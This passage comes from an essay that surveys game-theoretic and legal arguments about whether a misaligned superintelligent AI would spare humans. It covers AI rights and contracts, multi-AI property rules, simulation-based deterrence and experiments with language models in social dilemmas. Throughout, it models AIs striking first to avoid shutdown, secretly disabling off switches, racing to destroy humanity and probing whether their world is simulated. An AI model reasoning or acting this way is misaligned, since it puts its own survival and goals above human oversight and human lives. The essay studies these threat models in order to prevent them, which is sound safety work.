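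Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes the two sides towards this outcome. AIs are property, and a company would rather own an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has a reason to replace the misaligned AI. The state would help if the AI resisted. The AI has a reason to attack first, and decisively, because a failed or partial attack would provoke a counterattack. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

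Whether a right not to be shut down would solve the problem depends on the exact payoffs. In a version Salib and Goldstein consider, humans can still make the AI work for them, which leaves the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI then does better to obey than to fight for 1,000, and humans do better to exploit it than to leave it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans couldn't transfer the necessary 1,000 to the AI and still have more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI might also expect humans to withdraw the right later, since honouring it leaves them worse off.

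A contract in which humans and an AI promised not to attack each other wouldn't work, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose ordinary contracts that courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it.

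In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have yielded. The game now has two equilibria, peaceful trade and mutual attack, and trade is better for both sides. Contracts therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where the only reason to attack is fear that the other side will.

### How long would trade keep the peace?

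This result depends heavily on how patient the parties are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300, so no number of exchanges would be enough. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount factor per exchange has to be above 0.9994. Meeting that threshold takes less patience if the parties trade often. With one exchange a day, it corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.80.

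Trade must also have no predictable end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose both sides know that trade will stop being useful after a certain date, and that an attacker keeps whatever it has already earned. Once fewer than 1,667 exchanges remain, attacking is worth more than continuing to trade. Each side can foresee this, so each has a reason to attack slightly earlier, before the other does. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so peace can break down at the start.

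The 5,000 also leaves out what a victorious AI could keep producing with the resources it seized. If it could make at least 3 per round without humans, it would do better to attack, however patient it was. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails once humans have nothing useful to offer. They hope human labour will keep its value for a long time if the AI is short of something people don't need, such as specialised chips. An AI short of energy would have a reason to take the power supply and let humans starve. They also write that "we are dead either way" if an AI could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, so rights would make no difference in that case.

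Rights could even make a later war more dangerous, because an AI that owned property could use it to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their prisoner's dilemma, conflict is practically certain without rights, so granting rights can at worst delay it and make it more destructive. But they also say that the initial situation could be an assurance game, in which peace is possible without new rights. In that case, giving AIs the means to grow might start a war that would otherwise not have happened.

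To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. These duties would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and would require them to let regulators monitor how they used computing power. AIs would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. In Fearon's model, these rules are meant to keep p₂ close to p₁. They are useful only while humans can detect and punish violations.

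Another proposal is to make war more damaging to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. In the first example, raising the AI's losses in a war from 0.02 to 0.10 would increase the most it would concede from 7% to 15%. But humans would have to maintain the threat as the AI grew more capable, and the AI would have a strong reason to disable it secretly.

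Salib and Goldstein would also grant AIs rights before they become dangerous. Humans could still force such AIs to work for nothing, so paying them would be a costly sign that humans intended to cooperate. This would do more to reassure AIs about humans than to reassure humans about AIs, because a weak AI has every reason to honour its contracts, whatever it plans to do once it is strong.

In his own paper, Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on their growth, and AIs designed to analyse information much as humans do. He also suggests giving AIs citizenship or a democratic state of their own. One reason to give them territory is that enemies often limit a war by respecting something they both have, such as cities, borders or civilians. If an AI had none of these, humans would have less to offer it in return for sparing theirs.

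### When the strong keep their promises

Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about compromise. In a post titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, he wrote that Salib and Goldstein's 2024 paper of the same name matched many of his thoughts about AI governance. A discussion between Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's work on war, as Goldstein says in a LessWrong post, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

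Barnett argues that economists' models of war don't depend on shared values. The models often treat people, firms and countries as entirely selfish, yet they rarely predict that war will be the norm. He sees no reason why they should stop working when one party is an AI, and says their assumptions hold even when the parties differ greatly in power. The bargaining formula partly supports him, since there is always some deal that both sides prefer to a costly war. But it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will get much, or that the stronger will keep to the deal. Dai replies that humans can't know whether an AI that agrees to peace will dispossess them later, when it is even more powerful. He adds that societies have often killed or dispossessed classes that consumed much more than they produced.

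Two treaties that the United States signed in 1868 show how differently such promises can turn out. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie, the government set aside land that included the Black Hills for the Sioux, who had made the army's forts on the Bozeman Trail too hard to hold. It promised that the Sioux would lose none of this land unless three-quarters of their adult men agreed. Prospectors rushed in after an army expedition found gold in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took the hills with the signatures of only about a tenth of the men. By then the land had become more valuable and the Sioux less able to defend it. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that they were owed compensation, but they didn't get the land back.

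The other treaty let the Navajo return to part of their homeland after four years of internment in New Mexico. Keeping them there had been expensive, and few settlers wanted the land they returned to. The government later enlarged their reservation several times over, and it is now the largest in the country. But officials didn't leave the Navajo to govern themselves, and in the 1930s forced them to give up much of their livestock.

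Earth might be more like the Navajo's land than the Black Hills for a patient AI with other galaxies to reach, but the Black Hills are the better comparison for a young AI that needs materials quickly.

Profitable trade hasn't always protected the weaker side. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, frightening off foreign traders and damaging Portugal's economy. But they also cite a larger body of research that associates trade with peace, including a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. This is encouraging evidence about human groups, but neither group in those cities could cheaply replace the other with machines.

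Some treaties have held even though the stronger side could have broken them with little effort. In 1861 France recognised the independence of Monaco, which had no hope of resisting a French invasion, and Monaco is still a separate state. It has had to accept limits on its freedom, including a 1918 treaty that tied its policies to French interests. France also had to consider how other governments would react if it annexed a neighbour. An AI might have to consider similar reactions, but only if it shared the world with rivals.

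## Would several AIs with different goals agree to spare humans?

An AI that rules alone doesn't need anyone's trust, but if several AIs share power, each has to consider how the others would treat it if it fell behind, because a rival may improve faster or a successor may outgrow it. Each could therefore gain from a rule that the strong don't destroy the weak. Humans would be the first to benefit, and an AI that destroyed them would weaken a rule it might later need.

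In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller draws on a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson to argue that AIs with different goals might spare humans to protect their own property. Nobody can predict which AIs will form coalitions, so each might fear that it will one day be weak and that others will seize what it owns. Killing humans and taking their property would set a precedent for such seizures, while leaving humans alone would use only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources.

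Let w be the chance that an AI later becomes the weaker party, R what the rule would then save it, and C the cost of sparing humans. The rule gives the AI sufficient reason to spare them if:

wR > C

Suppose w is 1%, R is a tenth of all reachable resources and C is a billionth of them. The left side is then a thousandth, a million times C.

This calculation assumes that the rule will hold if the AI spares humans and fail if it doesn't. More realistically, sparing humans raises the rule's chance of holding by some smaller amount, d, and the condition becomes:

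wdR > C

With the same numbers, d only has to be more than one in a million. But d could be zero if other AIs would treat a fallen AI the same way whatever it had done to humans. C also has to include the risk that surviving humans will build a rival.

### Keeping the rule because others keep it

Suppose two AIs each hold resources worth 100. One will eventually become much stronger, and each thinks it has an even chance of being that one. Without the rule, the stronger AI seizes the weaker one's resources, but the fight destroys 20, so the winner ends up with 180 and the loser with nothing. Each AI therefore expects 90. With the rule, each keeps its 100. Destroying humanity brings in 1, which the AIs split if they both do it, but it ends the rule for good. A's payoff comes first:

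| | B spares humans | B destroys humans |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares humans** | 100, 100 | 90, 91 |
| **A destroys humans** | 91, 90 | 90.5, 90.5 |

This is an assurance game. An AI that expects the other AI to spare humans gets 100 by doing the same and only 91 by destroying them. If it expects the other to destroy them, it does slightly better by joining in. Because it has little to gain from killing people, it should spare them if it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the other AI will.

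The rule is valuable here only because fighting wastes resources. If the stronger AI could seize everything intact, each would expect 100 with or without the rule, and would do better to take the extra 1. An AI that thinks it has more than a 56% chance of becoming the stronger party also expects more than 100 without the rule. It might still want the rule if it dislikes gambling. For instance, an AI that values resources at their square root would prefer the rule unless it put its chance of being stronger above about 75%.

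### Retiring in a country run by robots

In *Prefer law to values*, Hanson (2009) argues that humans should care more about sharing a law with robots than about sharing values with them. Someone choosing a country to retire in has few skills to offer, so they mostly need its residents to respect property. Hanson thinks humans will be in the same position once robots are vastly more capable. Even a small share of a rich robot economy could pay for a comfortable life, provided the robots use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

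Miller repeats Hanson's observation that people don't murder rich pensioners for their money, even though many pensioners couldn't defend themselves. But young people expect to grow old, and old people have votes and relatives. An AI might also expect to become outdated, which would give it a similar reason to protect the weak, though it might not expect this if it could keep upgrading itself.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how law could protect people who have no power of their own. Everyone in a large group commits to siding with whoever is under attack, so anyone strong enough to dominate a neighbour still faces a much stronger majority. To loot a minority safely, the attackers would have to win over most of that majority at once. Anyone they approach may report them, and the risk grows with each new recruit. A successful looting would also make the next one easier to organise,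 so many of the looters would worry about becoming targets themselves.

Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, so both could restrain AIs. Both work best if power is widely spread. Three AIs that together had more power than everyone else would find it much easier to plot than millions of AIs would.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive asks why the rest of the United States doesn't confiscate Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to allow this and would easily win a civil war. Other Americans care about Alaskans to some extent, but Guive thinks the main reason is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards and the economy would collapse. Secure property is a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to.

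On this view, humans could live off their property even after their labour became worthless. That is an advantage over the contracts Salib and Goldstein propose, which keep the peace only while humans have something useful to sell. Guive points out that hunter-gatherers tolerate much less inequality than modern societies and often force successful hunters to share. If strong property rights come more from the needs of large economies than from human nature, AIs without human nature might still want them.

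### Creators and successors

An AI that plans to build a better AI faces the problem humans face now, because it wants its successor to keep serving it after the successor becomes the stronger of the two. Turchin compares this to a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver believes the traveller will pay on reaching town. Once there, the traveller has no selfish reason to pay, so the driver rescues only people who would pay anyway. Humans have already created the AI, so it is in the position of a traveller who has reached town. Turchin argues that its best hope of being served by its own successors is to act like the traveller who pays anyway, by being good to its creators.

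However, an AI may have better ways to control a successor than setting an example. If it can design the successor's goals, it can make the successor loyal regardless of how it treated humans. Turchin's argument is stronger if the AI can't do this reliably and the successor learns from history how to treat its creators. Even then, the successor might learn to respect only creators that are AIs.

In a letter to future AIs, which Turchin quotes, Hall calls the consciences humans have given them "clunky, preliminary, primitive" and asks them to study the problem that consciences solve. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the same book, Hall expects AIs to evolve "unselfish genes" and a morality better than ours, because humans have become better as they became smarter. But if the problem is how to cooperate with other powerful agents, an AI might improve its conscience by dropping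 the parts that protect everyone else.

A broader commitment, such as always honouring contracts, might be easier to explain to others. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an agent may want to change its goals to include this, since other agents would then be more willing to deal with it. An AI that did so while it still had contracts with humans would have to honour those too, unless it wrote in an exception.

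### An AI that can't control its own agents

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans describes an AI that leaves humans alone without any agreement. He starts from a "jungle" economy in which any agent can take everything from anyone weaker without giving anything up. An AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources takes everything. But a new paperclip maximiser starts with no power, so it has to acquire some first.

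Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI specialised in gaining power. A paperclip maximiser then faces the same control problem as its human makers. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, that AI will become stronger and seize its resources, leaving the maximiser with no paperclips. The maximiser therefore does better to make some paperclips without gaining more power.

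The AI can still switch on research assistants, because they can't take its resources. They won't switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason. The paperclip maximiser therefore gets everything it uses through voluntary trade, and its existence leaves humans no worse off.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give a power-seeking agent the goal of handing over the power it seizes. The agent would eventually have to stop accumulating power, but it would continue if it saw any chance of needing more. This is plausible, but the paperclip AI doesn't need to be certain of the agent's obedience to take the risk. Suppose it expects 100 paperclips from trade and 10,000 if the agent serves it faithfully. It should switch the agent on if it sees more than a 1% chance of faithful service, even if it would otherwise lose everything.

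Gans says the result also fails if an AI can improve itself while staying committed to its original goals, a possibility the paper leaves open. The result may fail too if an AI can run many copies of itself with the same goal, because the control problem, as Gans defines it, arises only between agents with different interests. The model excludes coalitions, so it can't show whether several AIs would agree to spare humans.

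### A rule that protects only AIs

Yudkowsky thinks the natural outcome of a world with many superintelligences is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", according to a passage quoted in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, he and Soares argue that two AIs can agree to leave each other's property alone without agreeing that most of Earth belongs to humans. They argue that other AIs would no more see an AI that took our property as a thief than we see a farmer as a thief for collecting a hen's eggs.

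A rule that protects every AI but not humans is a serious problem for the common-rule argument. It would protect any AI that later became weak just as well as a rule that also covered humans, and it would let the AIs use Earth. If AIs would trust this narrower rule just as much, d is zero and the condition fails.

#### Where to draw the line

AIs would have reason to reject a law that protects only the strong, because any of them might one day become too weak to qualify. A law that protects only AIs is safer for them, since no AI is going to turn into a human. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies such a clear division as the main danger. If everyone can see where the law would stop applying, the strong can join an attack on those outside it without much plotting, and can treat the attack as a special case that won't be repeated. The post recommends blurring the division with many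 kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, and never setting up separate laws for humans and robots.

Guive similarly thinks that AIs are more likely to take everything if a powerful and separate AI society suddenly meets humanity. His clearest example is the British colonisation of Tasmania, which destroyed Aboriginal society there. If different AIs instead gradually join mixed organisations, their relation to humans could be more like Amazon's to a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon doesn't rob him, even though it is far better at organising people and resources.

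The ice cream seller is safe partly because the people who might rob him live under the same law and could be robbed themselves. Historically, this protection has been weaker when a clear line separates the victims from everyone else. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes, and many lost farms and businesses. Other Americans kept investing because they didn't expect to be next.

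The line between who is protected and who isn't can also move. Guive recalls that the pastor Martin Niemöller at first supported Hitler and became a dissident after the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. An AI of an unusual design might fear that a rule protecting only AIs would later be narrowed to exclude it. This would give it some reason to defend humans, though it could also push for clearer protection of unusual AIs.

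#### Whose trust would an AI lose?

Guive argues that breaking promises to a weaker people can harm the stronger side. When President Andrew Jackson's government removed the Cherokees despite its treaties with them, other tribes became less willing to take American offers seriously, which made later wars worse. But the loss of trust was among other tribes, and settlers could still rely on one another's land titles. By analogy, destroying humans might frighten weak AIs that saw themselves as the next victims, while strong AIs went on trusting each other.

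The letter *An appeal to AI superintelligence* claims that sparing humans would be a strong signal of trustworthiness to other AIs. A commenter replying as an indifferent AI asked why other AIs would think less of it for killing humans, and questioned whether AIs would trade in a market at all when they could merge their goals.

Destroying humanity is strong evidence that an AI is untrustworthy only if trustworthy AIs would be much less likely to do it. Suppose half of all AIs are honest, meaning they keep agreements even when they could profit by breaking them. If honest AIs would destroy humanity 1% of the time and the rest would do so 10% of the time, an AI that has destroyed humanity has only a 9% chance of being honest. But if honest AIs see humans much as we see hens, they might do it 90% of the time and the rest 95%. An AI that has destroyed humanity would then have a 49% chance of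 being honest, barely below the original 50%.

Sparing humans is little evidence that an AI is honest, because it takes so few resources that a dishonest AI could easily do the same. But if other AIs treated killing humans as a warning sign, a dishonest AI would have a reason to spare them too. The AIs could therefore settle into a stable pattern in which none of them kills humans because doing so would look suspicious. They could also settle into one in which killing humans signals nothing to other AIs, so they don't have this reason to refrain.

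Past promises could tip them towards the first. Farmers make no promises to hens, but AIs may have signed contracts with humans or lived for years under human law. An AI that then killed its human partners would show that it breaks agreements when it can, which other AIs would want to know.

#### AIs that can read one another's minds

AIs wouldn't need such clues if they could check each other's intentions directly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that two AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third that both trust. Humans couldn't take part, because we couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat us.

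Guive replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. These are good reasons to expect AIs to have some trouble coordinating. But they might still have less trouble with each other than with humans, and even a modest advantage might be enough to make an AI-only rule work.

Miller concludes from this that if humans can't build AIs they understand, they may be safer with AIs that can't understand each other either. A commenter on the essay doubted that humans could build such AIs, since people who can't make an AI readable to themselves are unlikely to be able to make one that a superintelligence can't read.

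### A race in which each side breaks the rule

The common rule needs several AIs, but several AIs may also go to war. Suppose two of them are fighting over everything, worth 100, with equal chances of winning. An AI that uses Earth without regard for people gains a few days, which raises its chance to 60% if the other holds back. If both do it, neither gets ahead, and the damage costs each of them 1:

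| | B spares humans | B destroys humans |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares humans** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A destroys humans** | 60, 40 | 49, 49 |

Each AI now does better by destroying humans, whatever the other does, so they end up with 49 each when they could have had 50. In the first game, an AI gained only 1 by killing people and lost the rule's protection. In the race, it can gain a tenth of everything by killing them, and an AI that loses may not survive to benefit from any rule.

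In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano considers this kind of fight over shares the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He also worries that a weak AI still fighting humans might carry out threats to make them back down, or kill them because it has no other reliable way to stop them interfering. He thinks either kind of conflict is more likely to cause our deaths than an AI that doesn't care about us at all and kills us for resources.

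If Soares is right that one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage, the race would be short, but nobody would be left to enforce a common rule. If Christiano is right, humans would have to survive the fighting to benefit from any rule the AIs adopted afterwards.

The ability to make binding deals, which helps AIs exclude humans, could also help them avoid this race. If each could verify that the other was leaving Earth alone, both would prefer 50 to 49. Turchin, who also describes competition between AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, suggests that they could unite into one AI whose goals reflect the resources each contributed. That would end the race, but the united AI would have no rivals left to fear, so humans would survive only if one of the original AIs had wanted them alive.

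### Language models in social dilemmas

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI language models play a public goods game. Each player started with 100 points and either kept them or put them all into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but a single player does better by keeping its points. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed only 20%.

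This counts against the hope that smarter AIs will automatically be more cooperative. But keeping the points was the best choice for a player that cared only about its own score, so the result doesn't show that reasoning would make an AI break a rule it benefited from.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and standard strategies. They varied the chance that each round would be the last, which has the same effect as varying a player's discount factor. In such tournaments, a player usually gets 5 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Against an opponent that never cooperates again after a defection, a selfish player should cooperate only if the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing. When that chance was only 25%,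 Google's Gemini cooperated about 2% of the time, as a selfish player should, while OpenAI's model still cooperated about 96% of the time.

The models behaved worse in a simulated war. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and none ever chose to give in, though some reduced the level of violence. The crisis was fictional, and nobody's survival depended on the result.

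All these models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about prisoner's dilemmas and nuclear strategy. Their makers then trained them to behave in particular ways, which may explain why models from different companies played the same game so differently. A superintelligence with its own long-term goals and real power at stake might not behave like any of them. The public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma also didn't include a weak third party that the players could agree to protect or destroy.

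## Could simulators or distant civilisations give an AI a reason to spare humans?

An AI that has beaten every rival on Earth may still have to consider agents it can't see. Someone might be simulating its world, its probes might one day reach aliens, and a large enough universe would contain civilisations it could never contact. If any of them would reward an AI for sparing its makers, even an AI that neither cared about humans nor needed them would have a reason to keep them alive.

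### Nelson's threat

In a 2007 promise that Turchin quotes and explains, Nelson said that if humans built a friendly AI rather than a rogue one, the friendly AI would create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed and put the copy in a simulated world. If the copy destroyed the simulated humans, the friendly AI would switch it off. A real rogue AI couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it would have a reason to leave humanity alone.

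Nelson also promised that in 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise made in 2007 would have worked best, and then act as though he had made that one. One weakness, according to Turchin, is that a rogue AI may not believe that Nelson will have a friendly AI to ask, or that anyone will ever build one.

Bostrom calls this kind of influence "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation has a reason to please whoever might be running it. The simulators don't have to exist, as long as the AI takes the possibility seriously.

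Nelson's threat to switch off the copy would do little to deter a paperclip maximiser that cares only about real paperclips. If it is in a simulation, it can't make any real paperclips, so it loses nothing by being switched off. If it is in the real world, it gains a planet by destroying humanity. So it does better to attack, however likely it is to be the copy. The threat works better on an AI that wants to keep existing, but Soares argues that a competent AI would ignore such threats, because an agent known to give in to them will receive more.

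### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replaces the threat with a reward. Suppose a civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and spreads through a large part of the universe. The civilisation could then use a little of its wealth to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would only have to fool a young AI just clever enough to take over its world. If computer simulations weren't convincing, the civilisation could use real planets surrounded by fake stars.

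In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. To earn a reward, it has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out. It has to make this change before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real.

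If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, which it can use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over the real world can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. Suppose sparing humanity would mean giving up one planet:

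| | The world is real | The world is a paying simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI spares humans** | loses 1 planet | gains 10 planets |
| **AI destroys humans** | loses nothing | gains nothing |

Let q be the chance that the AI is in a paying simulation. If the only other possibility is that its world is real, sparing humans is the better choice when:

10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11

The AI therefore needs only about a 9% chance of being in such a simulation. An even smaller chance is enough if it might instead be in a simulation whose owners don't care what it does, because its choice makes no difference there. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that it is in a simulation whose owners don't care, an 18% chance that its world is real and a 2% chance that it is in a simulation that rewards it for sparing humanity. The expected reward is 0.2 planets and the expected loss is 0.18, so the AI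 should spare humanity. More generally, a tenfold reward is enough if a simulation that gives it is at least a tenth as likely as the real world.

After changing its code, the AI is free to conquer the rest of the universe. The more it explores, the more it will doubt that anyone would simulate so much, but by then it will have bound itself. Making such a lasting change to its code may be difficult, since Matolcsi admits that an AI would have to solve the alignment problem for itself first. He would let it take as long as it needed.

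This argument can support more than the lowest degrees of preservation, because whoever offers the reward sets the terms. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving people alone, minus an amount proportional to the number killed in the takeover. He would give only two for leaving some smaller population free, or for keeping everyone as conscious uploads. An AI that thought it equally likely to be in the real world or in a simulation offering these rewards would then keep people alive on Earth, rather than upload them, as long as this meant giving up fewer than eight extra planets.

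He would ask for more from an AI that only wanted to survive. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals but had instructions to protect the old AI. They would give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared humans, and at most 25% if it did neither. Such an AI would have little reason to keep power for itself, provided it trusted the successor to protect it.

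The offer gives people much less protection during the takeover. An AI that kills half of humanity gives up five planets if it is in a simulation. But if its world is real, even a slightly better chance of winning could be worth billions of stars. Matolcsi says his argument wouldn't stop an AI from attacking the United States with nuclear weapons if that helped it take over.

### How large the reward must be

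The AI's chance of being in a paying simulation depends on how often civilisations succeed and how many simulations the successful ones run. Let P be the chance that a civilisation like ours aligns its AI. Suppose each successful civilisation runs N simulations and pays R planets in each one where the AI spares humans. If sparing humans costs a real AI c planets, doing so is worthwhile when:

P × N × R > (1 − P) × c

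If P is 1% and c is one planet, N × R has to be more than 99, so ten simulations with a reward of ten planets each are enough. If P is one in a million, a successful civilisation has to give away about a million planets, which is a tiny number for a civilisation with 10²¹ stars.

Only the total reward, N × R, matters in this formula. One simulation with a reward of 1,000 planets gives the AI as much reason to spare humans as 100 simulations with rewards of ten planets each. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares says that the number of simulations therefore doesn't matter and that talk of fooling the AI is a distraction. Matolcsi agrees about the number for an ideal maximiser, but he would still run many simulations in case the first AI to take over is less sophisticated and pays more attention to the chance that its world is fake.

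The real AI may lose much more than one planet because, as the earlier estimates showed, it would mainly lose time. Matolcsi accepts this, and puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million of what the AI could reach, even if expanding aliens are only 100 million light-years away. He thinks people would readily commit one part in ten million to rewards. The reward would then be ten times the loss, and P would again have to be above 1/11. By Ord's figures, which leave out aliens, the reward would be 500 times the loss from a year's delay and 6,000 times the loss from a month's, so P would have to be above about one in 500 or one in 6,000, respectively.

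Matolcsi suggests ways to influence an AI that thinks humans had almost no chance of success. The simulators could make the simulated humans less competent than real ones, so that the AI would suspect there were better-organised civilisations outside the simulation. They could also tamper with the AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances, though he isn't sure this would be ethical. An AI in the real world would then have less reason to trust its own low estimate. But it might also distrust its reasoning about who is simulating it.

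### Seventy-five coin flips

Soares thinks P may be far too small. If someone gives humanity a 20% chance of aligning AI, that number may only reflect their ignorance of an outcome that is already practically certain. They shouldn't conclude that a fifth of the worlds that start from our position will succeed.

He makes the point using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that when a quantum event has two possible outcomes, both happen, in separate branches of reality. If the outcomes are equally likely, each branch has half the weight of the original. A branch that depends on 75 lucky coin flips of this kind has a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², and the reachable universe has roughly that many stars. If humanity survived only in such branches, the survivors could trade away every star they had and still secure only about one star for each world that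 failed.

The AI would lose far more from a month's delay than from giving up a star, so the deal would fail at far fewer coin flips. Even if the survivors gave away everything, 36 coin flips would be too many for them to make up for the delay. If they gave one part in ten million, 13 would be too many.

Matolcsi replies that history is too chaotic for the outcome to be so certain. For example, a war over Taiwan could halt chip production. He also sees no reason to count only the worlds that branch off from today, since a civilisation that branched off 200 years ago could make the same offer if it was similar enough that some of its people also worried about AI and wanted insurance.

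A commenter argued that if Soares's work reduces the risk of an AI takeover by just one part in ten billion, a few coin flips several decades ago must have changed humanity's chances by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵, because tiny accidents determined whether he was born. Soares accepts that flips 50 years ago could have made a large difference by changing who was born. He explains that 75 was the number at which survivors would no longer have enough resources to trade for a star, not an estimate of humanity's odds. But his rough guess is that saving a world already heading for disaster would now take more than 75 flips.

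Matolcsi's side has the stronger argument, because it is hard to see how anyone could justify a probability as low as 2⁻⁷⁵ for every civilisation like ours. But P can be much higher than that and still be too low. If P were one in ten billion, the survivors would have to give up about a sixth of their resources to make up for a month's delay.

Soares points out that including earlier branches means more survivors, but also many more lost worlds for them to rescue. They would also feel less attached to each one. He originally argued too that they couldn't tell which lost civilisations had really existed, so they would waste most of what they offered on imaginary ones. He withdrew this objection after Matolcsi proposed a bet and the two discussed its terms in private. The survivors could, for instance, look for real species that were about to launch a misaligned AI and sample from those.

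### Would the survivors pay?

Different AIs would want different things. Soares imagines that 1% of humanity's branches survive, 1% end up full of paperclips, 1% end up full of giant gold obelisks, and so on. Humans in the surviving branches would have to guess which AI had killed their counterparts before they could offer it anything.

This is a much smaller problem for survivors who run simulations than for those who try to strike a deal by reasoning alone. They can let each simulated society build its AI, see what the AI wants and reward it with that for sparing humanity. If obelisk-lovers make up 1% of real AIs and 1% of simulated ones, a real obelisk-lover has the same reason to spare humanity as it would if every AI loved obelisks. Matolcsi is right about this as long as the simulations reproduce the real mix of goals. An AI with a goal that the simulators had overlooked, or would never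 allow in a simulation, could infer that its world was real.

Some goals are also impossible to reward. An AI may want something so cruel that no decent civilisation would give it ten planets, or it may care only about its own Earth. Matolcsi would try to negotiate a substitute, such as 30 planets with robot foxes for an AI that loves hunting real ones, but he accepts that some AIs would refuse every compromise.

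Soares also objects that survivors may have better uses for their resources. He suspects that one large flourishing universe is more than twice as good as two half the size, in which case survivors would prefer to keep all their resources in the universe where they won. Matolcsi concedes that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, someone who wants as much happiness as possible wherever it occurs. He still wants the trade because he doesn't want AIs to kill his friends and their children, and he expects at least a few survivors to feel the same.

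A few people might be enough. If eight billion people shared the reachable universe equally, 800 of them could provide one ten-millionth of it by giving up their whole shares.

The survivors would have to keep their word after the danger had passed. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to that of a child who resolves to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on toys. Another commenter said that a young AI wouldn't know whether the survivors would keep their promise, so it would put the chance at one half. In the formula, a 50% chance only means that the survivors have to offer twice as much. The plan would therefore fail only if nearly everyone broke their promises, or if the AI could predict that they would.

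### Could an AI prove that its world is real?

Soares argues that an AI would recognise the real world by how much computing it contains. For example, it could factor enormous numbers or watch how a stock market full of human traders reacted to its trades, neither of which a simulation with little computing power could reproduce.

This is a good reply to the hope that today's laboratories could keep a superintelligence in doubt. It is much weaker against a civilisation with billions of galaxies, which would have the resources to run a demanding simulation and could also interfere with the AI's senses. The rule against testing also helps the simulators. Suppose the AI could run a test and find out for certain whether its world was real. If the world is real, the AI keeps Earth after testing. If it is simulated, the AI loses ten planets by testing. Testing first is therefore no better than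 attacking without testing, unless the AI can hide the test from the simulators.

Turchin prefers to keep the AI in doubt indefinitely. He suggests that it may be inside nested simulations with an unknown number of levels, and that someone may be testing its benevolence at each one. Even after escaping one level, the AI couldn't be sure it had reached the last. This would give it a continuing reason to behave well, whereas Matolcsi's plan depends on a single early commitment by the AI. But however many levels there might be, the AI still wouldn't know what the simulators at the top would reward.

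### Selling humans to aliens

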